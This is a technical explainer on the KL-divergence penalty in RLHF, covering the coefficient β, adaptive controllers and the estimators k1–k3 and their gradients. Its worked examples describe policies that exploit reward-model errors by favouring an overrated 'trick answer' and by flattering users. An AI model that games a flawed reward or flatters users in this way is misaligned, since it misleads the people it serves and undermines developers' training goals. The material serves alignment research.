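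A smaller β also doesn't change the relative probabilities of responses with equal rewards. By the ratio formula, two correct solutions to a mathematics problem that both earn a reward of 1 keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference. Xiao and colleagues object to the prior as unfair because the KL term passes on the reference's biases even if the reward reflects human preferences perfectly.

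GX-Chen and colleagues cancelled the prior among good answers. Their method adjusts the reward of every response above a quality threshold so that π* gives all of them the same probability, and it leaves other rewards unchanged. They tested it on a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model, using one reward model for training and another for evaluation. The policy trained with a standard method scored 1.28 on the second reward model. The adjusted reward raised this to 1.45 with the usual KL penalty and 1.60 with the KL divergence reversed, each with a standard error of about 0.1. Answers were also more varied by most measures. This is modest evidence from one small model, but it suggests that the reference policy's relative probabilities among good answers were not worth preserving in this experiment.

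The best defence of the prior is that nobody has a perfect reward model, so a Bayesian should not trust one blindly. Text written by people already contains much human knowledge and many human values. If a model of that text is roughly right, the reward only has to correct it, which is easier than specifying good behaviour from nothing, and the reward model only needs to work on familiar kinds of text. The worked example supports this up to a point, since at β = 1 the prior holds the trick answer to 1.3% even though that answer has by far the highest score.

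The defence creates a problem for the theory, though. It justifies the prior on the grounds that the reward may be wrong, but the formula for π* treats the reward as sound evidence and has no term for the chance that it is wrong. The reference's low probability for the trick answer offsets the error at β = 1 but not at β = 0.25. So the defence is a good argument for having some prior and a β large enough for the prior to affect the result, but it does not determine how large β should be. It also comes close to Ouyang and colleagues' overoptimization argument for the penalty.

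### The weight of the evidence

Levine admits that setting the probability of optimality to exp(r) might look like "a peculiar and arbitrary choice", but defends it because the resulting posterior is natural. The choice has a more concrete interpretation when the reward model is fitted to human comparisons, since under the Bradley–Terry model exp(r(a) − r(b)) is the odds that a labeler prefers a to b. At β = 1, the posterior odds of a over b are then the reference's odds multiplied by the labelers' odds. If the reference gives equal probability to Xiao and colleagues' two answers, the posterior splits 51 to 49 between them, as the labelers did.

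Developers usually set β well below 1. Dividing the reward by β raises the labelers' odds to the power 1/β, which is like counting the same verdict 1/β times. At β = 0.1, the 51–49 split becomes 60–40, and at β = 0.01 it becomes 98–2. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05, which counts each verdict 20 times and raises the odds for a 1-point reward gap from 2.7:1 to nearly 500 million:1.

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, considers when a trained model can safely be treated as a predictor that has updated on some observation. They describe β as setting the strength of the update. A large β makes a modest update, and no penalty makes an infinite one, as if the reward were "absolute truth". A reader commenting on their essay compared ordinary RLHF to updating on an imaginary dataset that contains each training example 50 times.

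β would have a proper Bayesian meaning if it described how noisy the reward is. Noisier scores deserve less weight, so a less accurate reward model would call for a larger β, and a developer could estimate β from the reward model's errors. The developers in the earlier examples did not choose it that way: Jaques and colleagues went by the sound of the melodies, and Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks by a target divergence. Without an independent estimate of the noise, calling exp(r/β) "evidence" describes the policy that training aims for and leaves open whether anyone should want it.

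Even a well-estimated β would be a single number for every response, as if the reward model were equally reliable on familiar and unfamiliar ones. In the worked example, the reward model scores the two common answers correctly and errs only on the rare trick answer. At β = 0.25, that 6-point error multiplies the trick answer's weight by e^24, about 26 billion, and the update treats this error the same way as the good answer's correct score.

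Hubinger and colleagues suggest rewards whose size has a definite meaning. A developer could ask people for the probability that an output has some property and use its logarithm as the reward. Failing that, a bounded reward at least limits how large the update can be. Capping the scores in the worked example at 1 would cut the trick answer's probability from 90.5% to 0.3% at β = 0.25 and raise average true quality to 0.95. The cap works so well here because the trick answer's excess score lies entirely above it. In practice, a developer would have to know which high scores to disbelieve, and a cap also erases real differences among very good responses.

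It can also be unclear what the reward is evidence of. Hubinger and colleagues contrast a reward for having a cat in a camera's view, which corresponds to a clear condition, with a reward for how beautiful people find the image. A policy could raise the second reward by producing beautiful scenes, scenes that one rater happens to like, or scenes that flatter the rater. All of these fit the same scores, so a correct update on the reward may still be an update toward the wrong condition.

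### Whether training reaches the posterior

In a small enough problem, training reaches the predicted posterior or comes close to it. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a simple policy to choose among 100 options for 3,000 steps. Two options had high rewards, 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference gave the first about 6.7 times the probability of the second. The ratio formula predicts that the policy should switch its preference to the second as β falls below 0.132. In the experiment, the switch occurred between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

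The posterior is harder to reach with language models. The same team asked a 3-billion-parameter model to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Because the rewards were equal, the odds between 1 and 2 should have stayed as they were in the reference. Yet all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, at several values of β, ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the untrained model already favoured, while any run that settled on 2 reversed the reference's preference. These runs collapsed further than their objective required, so the objective cannot be the only cause of the collapse.

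Hubinger and colleagues note that reinforcement learning matches the posterior only in the limit of enough training, and that nobody had established how fast language models approach that limit. They see the loss of variety in RLHF models as a sign that training stops short of it, and blame the direction of the divergence, since KL(π‖π*) can stay fairly low when the policy omits many of the target's responses. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests minimising the reverse, KL(π*‖π), which might preserve more of the model's variety and abilities. GX-Chen and colleagues doubt that direction matters much in itself. In their simulations, a policy restricted to a simple bell curve reached different solutions depending on the direction, but a flexible policy matched a target with several peaks either way. On that view, direction matters to the extent that a language model cannot match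 its target.

Training may fall short of the posterior π* for ordinary reasons. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no setting of the network's parameters that produces π* exactly. Training also starts from the reference and learns only from responses the policy writes. In the worked example, the policy initially writes the trick answer once in 1,000 attempts, and a run that never samples it gets no direct signal that its score is 3. Without the trick answer, the posterior at β = 0.25 is 96% good answers and 4% dull ones, with an average true quality of 0.96, so falling short of the full posterior would greatly improve the results here. If real reward models have errors of this kind, some of the success of RLHF at small values of β may come from training that never reaches its stated target, and longer or more thorough training would then make the results worse.

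### What the theory leaves open

Korbak and colleagues call their proposal preliminary and list several gaps in it. They take the reward model as given, although they note that disagreements among labelers make it doubtful that there is one true reward to learn. Their account does not explain the square-root relationship between reward and divergence that Bai and colleagues found. They also concede that it offers only limited guidance on choosing hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training. The most important of these for the penalty is β, and the formula gives the best policy for each value of β but does not show which value to choose.

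## The coefficient: trading reward against drift

The theory does not determine the value of β, but it defines β as the number of reward points that offsets one nat of divergence from the reference policy. A policy trained to its optimum moves away from the reference until another nat of divergence would add less than β to the reward.

### β as a slope

For a given reward and reference policy, there is a highest average reward that any policy can reach at each amount of divergence. Plotting that reward against the divergence gives the optimal reward–KL curve, and every tilted policy π* lies on it. The slope of the curve at the point that corresponds to β is β itself:

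dE[r] / dKL = β

The penalized objective is highest where the slope of reward against KL equals β. Suppose β is 0.1. Where the slope is 0.3, moving slightly further from the reference policy increases the reward by 0.3 points per nat and the penalty by only 0.1, so the policy can still improve. Where the slope is 0.05, the policy improves by moving back, because the penalty falls faster than the reward.

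In the earlier example of a plain and a flattering answer, the best policy at β = 1 flatters 23% of the time, with a divergence of 0.073 nats. At β = 0.5 it flatters 45% of the time, with a divergence of 0.408 nats. Lowering β therefore raises the average reward by 0.219 points and the divergence by 0.334 nats, a gain of 0.65 points per nat. This falls between the two values of β, as it should, because β equals the reward gained per extra nat at the optimum.

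How far the policy moves at a given price depends on how widely the rewards of the reference policy's responses vary. The easiest case to solve is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The tilt multiplies the probability of each reward r by exp(r/β), which adds r/β to the exponent of the bell curve:

−(r − μ)²/(2σ²) + r/β = −(r − μ − σ²/β)²/(2σ²) + constant

The right-hand side is another bell curve of the same width, with its centre shifted up by σ²/β. That shift is the gain in average reward. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the two policies equals the divergence between the two bell curves, which is the squared shift divided by 2σ²:

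gain = σ²/β

KL = σ²/(2β²)

Eliminating β leaves a square-root law:

gain = σ√(2 KL)

With σ = 1, the formulas give these values:

| β | Gain in reward | KL, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 |

Halving β doubles the reward gain and quadruples the KL divergence. The first nat of divergence adds 1.41 points of reward and the eighth adds 0.26, about what the penalty subtracts per nat at β = 0.25. Both results assume that the reference policy's rewards follow a normal distribution even far from the mean. At β = 0.25 the average response scores 4 standard deviations above the reference's mean, and only about one reference response in 32,000 scores that high. At β = 0.1 the reference would score as high as the average response less than once in 10^22 attempts, so nobody can check by sampling whether rewards are still normally distributed at that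 level.

### The square-root law in training runs

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained policies with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters and plotted the reward model's score against the square root of the KL divergence during training. The curves were nearly straight and roughly parallel for models of different sizes trained against the same reward model.

Bai and colleagues reason that the initial policy had not been trained for this reward, so a small change to it should change the reward in proportion to the size of the change. The KL divergence starts at its minimum of zero, so it grows with the square of the change. The gain in reward is then proportional to √KL as long as the change is small, and they took the straight lines as a sign that most of RLHF stays within that range. This explanation does not need a bell curve. The bell-curve formula describes the best policies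 for different values of β, however far they have moved.

Bai and colleagues also note that reward model optimization resembles rejection sampling, in which a developer draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the best k. The kept responses have a KL divergence of log(N/k) from the reference, so keeping the top 1% gives a divergence of 4.6 nats. If rewards are normally distributed with σ = 1, the kept responses average 2.67 points above the mean, while the optimal policy at the same divergence would average 3.03 points above it.

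They then guessed that the straight line might be an upper bound on the reward available at each divergence. This is true for normally distributed rewards, since no policy beats the tilted one. The bound fails when a rare response has an unusually high reward. In the two-answer example, the reference's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3, so the line predicts a gain of 0.27 at 0.41 nats, but the best policy gains 0.35.

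### Trained policies against the optimum

The slope rule describes optimal policies, and Ziegler and colleagues measured how close real training gets to them. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with the classifier of positive reviews as the reward. Because they knew the reward exactly, they could estimate the optimal policy for each β by drawing many continuations from the reference and weighting each by exp(r/β).

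After two million training continuations, the number used in the main experiments, PPO's policies still fell well short of the optimal reward at the same divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. Two runs with the same β but different lengths can therefore end with different rewards and divergences, and neither has to match the values the formula gives.

The estimate of the optimum works only for small divergences, because finding responses typical of a policy K nats away takes roughly e^K samples from the reference policy. That is about 22,000 samples at 10 nats and almost 500 million at 20. The trained policies kept gaining reward at divergences too large to check this way, while their text became less natural.

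### The reward's scale

Only the ratio of reward to β affects the optimal policy, so a published β is hard to interpret without the spread σ of the rewards it was used with. In the formulas for normally distributed rewards, the KL divergence is half the square of σ/β. A β of 0.1 is a mild penalty if scores typically vary by 0.1 points and a very weak one if they vary by 5.

Developers handle the reward's scale in different ways. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to mean 0 and variance 1. In *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on its open chat models, Meta's team combined a helpfulness score with a safety score that took priority on risky prompts. They then whitened the result (standardised its mean and spread), partly to balance it against the KL penalty. In *trlX*, a paper on an open-source training library, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) divided rewards by a running estimate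 of their standard deviation and found that this improved results significantly. Bai and colleagues used the raw score, but remarked that they had no good reason to except that earlier work had done so.

The coefficient needed to reach a given divergence depends on the reward's shape as well as its spread. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) compared a raw reward with its log-sigmoid, which flattens out at high scores. Raising the raw score from 2 to 4 raises the transformed score by only 0.11. Comparing policies at equal divergence required a smaller coefficient for the transformed reward, because moving further from the reference gains little once the reward has flattened out. Even among raw rewards, the coefficients ranged from 0.169 to 0.32 for harmlessness alone and from 0.057 to 0.173 for a 70–30 mix of helpfulness and harmlessness.

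### Published values

| System | Scale of the reward | β |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news summaries (2019) | mean 0, variance 1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2, Reddit summaries (2019) | mean 0, variance 1 | 0.03 |
| InstructGPT (2022) | shifted so that demonstrations average 0 | 0.02 |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | raw score | 0.001 |
| Llama 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters (2023) | whitened | 0.01 |
| Llama 2, 34 and 70 billion parameters (2023) | whitened | 0.005 |
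| trlX, Reddit summaries (2023) | divided by running standard deviation | 0.005 |

The values differ by a factor of 100, partly because the rewards are on different scales. Most of them are too small to be what stopped the policy from drifting further. With rewards of standard deviation 1, the bell-curve formula puts the optimum for β = 0.01 at 5,000 nats. In practice, rewards would stop rising and training would end long before the policy drifted that far. Bai and colleagues saw divergences below 100 nats, so their penalty never subtracted more than 0.1 from the reward, a difference that moves a predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%. They wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

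When β is small, the length of training largely determines how far the policy drifts from the reference. Meta trained Llama 2 for 200 to 400 PPO iterations and used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. A small β does little to limit ordinary drift, but it still significantly penalizes the rare response whose log-probability is hundreds of nats lower under the reference than under the policy. At β = 0.01, a gap of 500 nats subtracts 5 points from the reward.

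### What InstructGPT's sweeps found

In one of two experiments that varied little besides β, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rate responses from policies trained with different coefficients. Ratings were best at β of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. This is good evidence that a moderate penalty helped in a run of that length, but a policy with no penalty might have done as well if training had stopped sooner.

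The second experiment tested whether a stronger penalty could repair the damage reinforcement learning had done to other abilities. The damage was clearest on two reading tests: SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, and DROP, which also requires some arithmetic. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 58.9 on SQuAD and 25.4 on DROP, while the policy trained with the ordinary penalty scored 48.1 and 21.6.

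The team then removed the extra pretraining term from the objective, used the pretrained GPT-3 as the reference, and raised β in steps up to 2.0, a hundred times the default. The losses on SQuAD and DROP, whose text is unlike the training prompts, remained, and the reward fell sharply at the largest values. Adding the pretraining term back at a high enough weight recovered the losses, and the released version of that size scored 58.3 on SQuAD and 23.9 on DROP.

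### Seeds and the target-KL controller

Ziegler and colleagues found that policies trained with the same fixed β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. Similarly, in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), the final reward did not rise steadily with the final divergence across a series of policies trained with different coefficients. The paper attributes this to noise in training.

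The shape of the objective probably explains part of this. In the bell-curve case with σ = 1 and β = 0.25, the optimum is at 8 nats, where the penalised reward is 4 − 2 = 2. The penalised reward is 1.96 at 6 nats and 1.97 at 10, both less than 2% below the optimum. Because the objective is so flat in this range, small random differences can leave two runs at different KL values.

Their solution was to choose the divergence and let β vary. After each update a target-KL controller measures the divergence and adjusts the coefficient:

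e = clip((KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2)

β ← β × (1 + 0.1 e)

The error e is the measured divergence minus the target, divided by the target and clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive continuations and 10 nats for happy ones, and each continuation was only 24 tokens long.

If the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9, the gap is 50% of the target, the clip cuts it to 20%, and β rises by 2%. If the divergence stays that high, β doubles in about 35 updates. Any divergence above 7.2 nats gives the same 2% rise, and any below 4.8 gives a 2% fall. With 1,024 continuations in each batch, 35 updates used less than 2% of the two million continuations in a run, so β had plenty of time to settle. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) used the same rule but adjusted β twice as fast, which cuts the doubling time to 18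 updates.

Setting a KL target also keeps the final policy from depending on the scale of the rewards. If every reward doubles, a policy trained with a fixed β moves further from the reference, but a controller that holds the KL at its target also doubles β, so the policy ends up where it was. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, β settles at σ/√(2 × target), which is 0.29σ for a target of 6 nats and 0.22σ for a target of 10.

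### Other ways of holding a divergence

Two years earlier, Schulman and colleagues had tried a cruder rule in the PPO paper. They doubled β whenever the divergence exceeded 1.5 times the target and halved it whenever the divergence fell below the target divided by 1.5. With a target of 6 nats, that rule would leave β alone between 4 and 9 nats and double it at 9.1. The starting value hardly mattered, because β adjusted quickly. But the rule controlled the divergence between successive policies rather than the divergence from a fixed reference policy, and it performed worse than clipping in their experiments.

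Large adjustments to β are better suited to controlling the change per update than to controlling divergence from a fixed reference. The change per update responds at once to a new β. Divergence from the reference builds up over hundreds of updates and takes time to come down, so a rule that doubled β at every reading in the meantime would probably overshoot. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) still uses the doubling rule for the change per update, with a target of 0.02 nats, and keeps β between 0.01 and 5.

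Overshooting is a known problem in safe reinforcement learning, where a system has to keep some measured cost, such as collisions, under a limit. The usual method multiplies the cost by a coefficient and raises the coefficient while the cost exceeds the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that this coefficient adds up all past errors, so it keeps rising until the cost is back under the limit. By then the coefficient is too high, and the system oscillates. Ziegler and colleagues' β accumulates errors in the same way, although they describe their rule as a proportional controller.

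Stooke and colleagues addressed this with a PID controller, a method from industrial control that responds to the current error (proportional), the sum of past errors (integral) and how fast the error is changing (derivative). The derivative term gets smaller while the error is shrinking. On Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with safety limits, the method gave the best results reported at the time.

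*Pixelis* (2026), a system that reasons about images, adjusts β with a PID controller that holds the divergence between 0.10 and 0.20 nats per token, or 10 to 20 nats over a 100-token response. Its developers tuned the controller to reach the target within 200 steps and overshoot by less than 10%. They report that it settles faster than a purely proportional rule.

Other methods keep the one-term controller but change its details. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a language model to design power-converter circuits, multiplies β by an exponential of the gap in nats, so its step size depends on the size of the target, unlike in Ziegler and colleagues' rule. *ClaHF* (2026) uses a controller like Ziegler and colleagues' to train text classifiers. Both set a minimum and a maximum for β.

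The crudest way to control drift is to stop training once the divergence reaches a limit, but this can end a run too early if the divergence overshoots and then comes back down. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) plotted reward against divergence over the course of ordinary RLHF and found a hook-shaped curve, in which the policy moved too far from the reference and then returned part of the way while its reward held up.

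### What a target leaves open

A KL target fixes how far the policy drifts from the reference on average. Runs with different algorithms, seeds or reward models that are all held to 6 nats drift equally far, so any difference in reward between them comes from how effectively they used that drift. But someone still has to choose the target, and that choice is no easier to justify than a choice of β. Meeting the target also doesn't show that the drift improved the policy.

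In the earlier example with a dull, a good and a trick answer, the policy that gave the trick answer nine times out of ten was 6.04 nats from the reference, which is almost exactly the target that Ziegler and colleagues chose for descriptive text.

A KL target can do harm that a fixed β would not, because the controller lowers β when the KL is below the target. In the example, a policy that always gives the good answer is only 1.2 nats from the reference, and no mixture of dull and good answers is further away. A controller with a target of 6 nats would therefore keep lowering β until the policy found the trick answer. A floor on β, like the one in *PowerGenie*, limits this if it is high enough.

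Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, describe a case where the error comes from the training data. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Labelers compare the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this single comparison has a 27% chance of going the wrong way. If it does, a reward model trained to fit the data completely pushes the third response's score above the first's without limit, so no fixed β can keep the policy from shifting toward the third response. A KL target would limit the divergence, but the policy would still move toward the wrong response. When a few responses have extreme scores, the severity of the problem depends on how common such scores are under the reference policy.

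### The return to small fixed values

By 2026 the adaptive controller had become unusual in mainstream RLHF. Lambert writes that practice has returned to a small fixed β, and that many recipes for training on problems with checkable answers use no penalty. The open-source training code open-instruct, for example, uses a fixed β of 0.05.

The change is easiest to follow in TRL, Hugging Face's widely used open-source library. For version 0.11, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation lists adaptive control as the default, with a starting β of 0.2 and a target of 6.0. It also lists a separate early-stopping limit called "target_kl", set to 1.0, which was easy to confuse with the controller's target. The developers had also written a second trainer, which the release notes *pypi trl 0.9.3* describe as closer to OpenAI's PPO implementation. In version 0.12 this trainer replaced the old one,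 which removed the adaptive controller.

The documentation for the current version, also titled *PPO Trainer*, lists a fixed coefficient of 0.05 and no target. OpenAI used the same value in its 2020 study of Reddit summaries, and the new trainer follows a detailed reproduction of that study. Hugging Face probably dropped the controller because OpenAI's study did not use one, not because a test had shown that it worked badly. In Hugging Face's benchmark of the new trainer on a one-billion-parameter model, a judge model preferred the trained policy's summaries 64.7% of the time, against 33.0% for the SFT model's.

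TRL's PPO trainer has since become less central. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) announcement does not list PPO among the stable training methods, and the documentation classifies it as "experimental". Controllers like Ziegler and colleagues' remain available elsewhere, including PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* and OpenDILab's *kl controller*.

Keeping β fixed is reasonable, because a controller replaces one setting with several (a target, an adjustment speed and usually limits on β), and developers still have to find the target by trial and error. Where a fixed β is too small to stop the policy from drifting, they can watch the divergence during training, as Lambert recommends, and use held-out evaluations to decide when to stop. Runs will then still end at different divergences, as they did for Ziegler and colleagues. To compare them, researchers can record reward and divergence throughout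 training, as *Dense Reward for Free* did, and use whole curves instead of end points.

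## Computing the penalty: rewards, loss terms and estimators

Whether developers fix β or let a controller adjust it, the training code has to estimate the divergence from the policy's own responses. It does this one token at a time. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum:

log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = Σ_t log(π(y_t) / π_ref(y_t))

Here y_t is the token at position t, and π(y_t) is short for the probability that the policy gives it after the prompt and the earlier tokens. The divergence splits up in the same way:

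KL(π‖π_ref) = E[Σ_t KL_t]

KL_t is the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference policy's probabilities for the next token at position t. It is a sum with one term for each token in the vocabulary, perhaps 50,000, so a computer can easily calculate it exactly. Only the average, E, over the texts that the policy might have written up to that point requires sampling.

### One training step

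*Regularization*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF textbook, gives the calculation as a few lines of code. The policy writes a complete response to a prompt, and the code runs the text through the policy and the reference model once each. At each position, each model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The code therefore shifts the outputs by one place to align them with the text, then looks up the probability each model gave to the token that actually appears. The difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities is that token's log-ratio.

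Suppose the response is "Great question!" followed by the token that marks the end of a response, which the policy has to choose like any other. The reward model scores the complete response once, and the code adds that score to the last token's reward. With a score of 1.2 and β = 0.05, the rewards are:

| Token | π | π_ref | log(π/π_ref) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.609 | −0.080 |
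| question | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.118 | −0.006 |
| ! | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.693 | +0.035 |
| End of response | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.405 | 1.2 − 0.020 = 1.180 |

The log-ratios sum to 1.44 nats, so the penalty is 0.07 and the response's total reward is 1.13. The exclamation mark adds a small bonus because the policy gave it a lower probability than the reference did.

### In the reward or in the loss

RLHF with PPO usually subtracts β times the log-ratio from each token's reward, as in the last column. PPO then treats the penalty like any other reward. Its value function learns to predict the remaining score and penalties together, so a token's advantage reflects any divergence that follows it. If "Great" tends to lead into text that is unlikely under the reference, PPO will make "Great" less probable too. Because the penalty is part of the advantage, PPO's clipping also limits the penalty's effect in each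 batch. The log-ratios stay fixed at their values from when the policy generated the batch.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used for its reasoning model R1, puts the penalty in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, instead. GRPO has no value function. It samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The KL penalty is a separate term that the code recalculates at every step. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* and noted that the KL term in the loss is normally neither normalised nor clipped.

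When only the reward is normalised, β no longer sets a fixed trade-off between reward and penalty. For example, if four of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0, the standard deviation is 0.5. Dividing by it doubles the reward for a correct answer while the penalty stays the same. If only one answer is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the reward triples. If all eight answers earn the same reward, the reward term vanishes and only the penalty moves the policy, back toward the reference. To preserve the trade-off that β sets, Liu and colleagues recommend combining the reward and the penalty before normalising.

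### Three estimators

GRPO's loss term is also not the plain log-ratio. It comes from Schulman's 2020 post, which compares three ways to estimate a KL divergence from samples when the code has stored only the probability of each sampled token. With δ = π_ref(y_t)/π(y_t), they are:

k1 = −log δ

k2 = ½ (log δ)²

k3 = δ − 1 − log δ

For the four tokens above, they give:

| Token | δ | k1 | k2 | k3 |
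|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.20 | 1.609 | 1.295 | 0.809 |
| question | 0.89 | 0.118 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| ! | 2.00 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
| End of response | 0.67 | 0.405 | 0.082 | 0.072 |
| Sum | | 1.440 | 1.624 | 1.195 |

k1 is the log-ratio itself. Its average over many samples is exactly the divergence, but individual values scatter widely and can be negative. k2 is never negative and scatters less, but its average is slightly wrong. k3 adds δ − 1 to the log-ratio. The average of δ over the policy's own tokens is Σ π × (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1, so the addition averages to zero and k3 stays correct on average. It also tends to be low when the log-ratio is high, which evens out the scatter.

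Schulman tested the three estimators on two normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005 nats, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. Reducing the typical error to the size of the divergence would therefore take about 400 samples with k1 and two with k3. k2 was off by only 0.2% on average. When the true divergence was 0.5 nats, the standard deviations were much closer, at 2 times the true value for k1, 1.73 for k2 and 1.7 for k3, but k2 was 25% too high on average. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2.

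That conclusion holds when the two distributions are fairly close. If the policy has almost stopped using a token that the reference likes, δ can be enormous. At δ = 1,000, k1 is −6.9 and k3 is 992, so one rare token can dominate a batch. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) show in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that k3 has no guaranteed advantage over k1, and find that k3's variance can grow without bound in practice. Liu and colleagues add that k3 is correct on average only if the policy can produce everything the reference can. They give a case where the true divergence is 0.69 nats and k3 averages 0.19.

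### Differentiating an estimate

Schulman wanted a good estimate of the divergence's value. GRPO instead uses k3 as a loss term, where the value hardly matters. Training depends on the gradient, the rates at which the loss changes with each model parameter. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) showed that a correct estimate of the divergence can have an incorrect gradient.

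Write ∇ for the gradient. By the product rule, the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π log(π/π_ref) has two parts:

∇KL = Σ ∇π × log(π/π_ref) + Σ π × ∇log π

Since π × ∇log π is the same as ∇π, the last sum is the gradient of Σ π. Probabilities always add up to 1, so that sum is zero. The rest can be written as an average over the policy's own samples:

∇KL = E[log(π/π_ref) × ∇log π]

All of the true gradient therefore comes from changes in how often the policy produces each response. Software that differentiates an estimate on a response already written cannot take account of this, because it treats the sample as given. It differentiates only the formula, with these results:

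- The gradient of k1 is ∇log π, because the reference is frozen and drops out. Its average is zero, so k1 as a loss term adds noise and no penalty.
- The gradient of k2 is log(π/π_ref) × ∇log π, whose average is exactly the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref). The estimator with the wrong value has the right gradient.
- The gradient of k3 is (1 − δ) × ∇log π. Its average is −Σ π_ref × ∇log π, which is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence in the other direction.

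Two later papers, *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), derive the same three results. Tang and Munos use "reverse KL" for KL(π_ref‖π), whereas most of the literature uses it for KL(π‖π_ref).

Putting the penalty in the reward avoids the problem, because the code then treats the log-ratio as a fixed number that multiplies ∇log π, which is the correct formula. However, k3 does not work in the reward. In the earlier example, where the reference chooses the flattering answer over the plain one 10% of the time, we can calculate the average gradient with respect to the log-odds of flattery. A positive value pulls the policy back toward the plain answer.

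| Penalty term | Policy flatters 50% | Policy flatters 99% |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) | 0.549 | 0.067 |
| k1 in the reward, or k2 as a loss | 0.549 | 0.067 |
| k1 as a loss | 0 | 0 |
| k3 as a loss | 0.400 | 0.890 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.149 | −0.823 |

The negative number means that the penalty drives the policy further from the reference. When the policy flatters 99% of the time, k3 is 1.4 for a flattering answer but 84.5 for a plain one, which is 90 times as probable under the reference as under the policy. Putting k3 in the reward therefore penalizes the policy for moving back toward the reference.

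k3 as a loss has the right sign here and even a stronger pull, but nearly all of that pull comes from the 1% of plain answers. Batches of eight responses contain no plain answer 92% of the time. In those batches k3's factor, 1 − δ, is 0.90, against a log-ratio of 2.29 for the correct gradient. Liu and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry: the factor can never exceed 1 for tokens the policy overuses, and it can become hugely negative for tokens it underuses. They mention a bounded alternative from the model MiniMax-01, whose factor is simply π − π_ref and so always lies between −1 and 1.

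Reversing the direction also changes the policy that training aims for. Tang and Munos give the best policy for a reward minus β × KL(π_ref‖π) as

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the worked example with a dull, a good and a trick answer, exponential tilting at β = 1 gave the trick answer 1.3% and an average true quality of 0.49. The reversed penalty gives it 62%, and the average true quality falls to −1.70. That policy is 3.6 nats from the reference by KL(π‖π_ref) and only 1.0 nat by KL(π_ref‖π), which averages over the reference's responses and so almost ignores something the reference does once in 1,000 attempts. A developer who adds k3 to the loss to keep a policy away from rare responses gets a penalty that is poorly suited to it.

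This comparison treats a whole response as one choice, but real code applies k3 to each token. Tang and Munos note that the token-by-token version does not correspond to any standard divergence between whole responses. It averages over prefixes generated by the policy and over next tokens weighted by their probability under the reference.

### Tokens and their consequences

Applying the correct k2 to each token also leaves something out. An early token affects which later text the policy writes, and hence how much it diverges there. Tang and Munos write the full gradient as

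∇KL = E[Σ_t (Σ_{s≥t} log(π(y_s)/π_ref(y_s))) × ∇log π(y_t)]

in which each token answers for its own log-ratio and all the later ones. A token-level loss keeps only the token's own. In the "Great question!" example, the factor for "question" is 0.118 in a token-level loss and −0.170 in the full gradient, because the exclamation mark that follows has a negative log-ratio. The reward placement includes the later terms automatically, through the advantage.

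Liu and colleagues prove that k1 in the reward and k2 as a loss have the same gradient, but their proof treats the response as a single action, so it applies to the square of the summed log-ratio. Implementations that square each token's log-ratio separately get only part of the gradient.

### Experiments on the choice of estimator

The choice between the k3 loss and the correct gradient seems to matter more when the policy is far from the reference. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems at β = 0.001, the two methods gave similar curves of reward against divergence, probably because the two directions of KL are almost equal when the policies are close. They then removed the reward and trained the 8-billion-parameter model only to match a 70-billion-parameter one, starting far away from it. The correct token-level gradient reduced KL(π‖π_ref),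 while k3 made little progress. A gradient that also counted each token's effect on later tokens reduced it faster.

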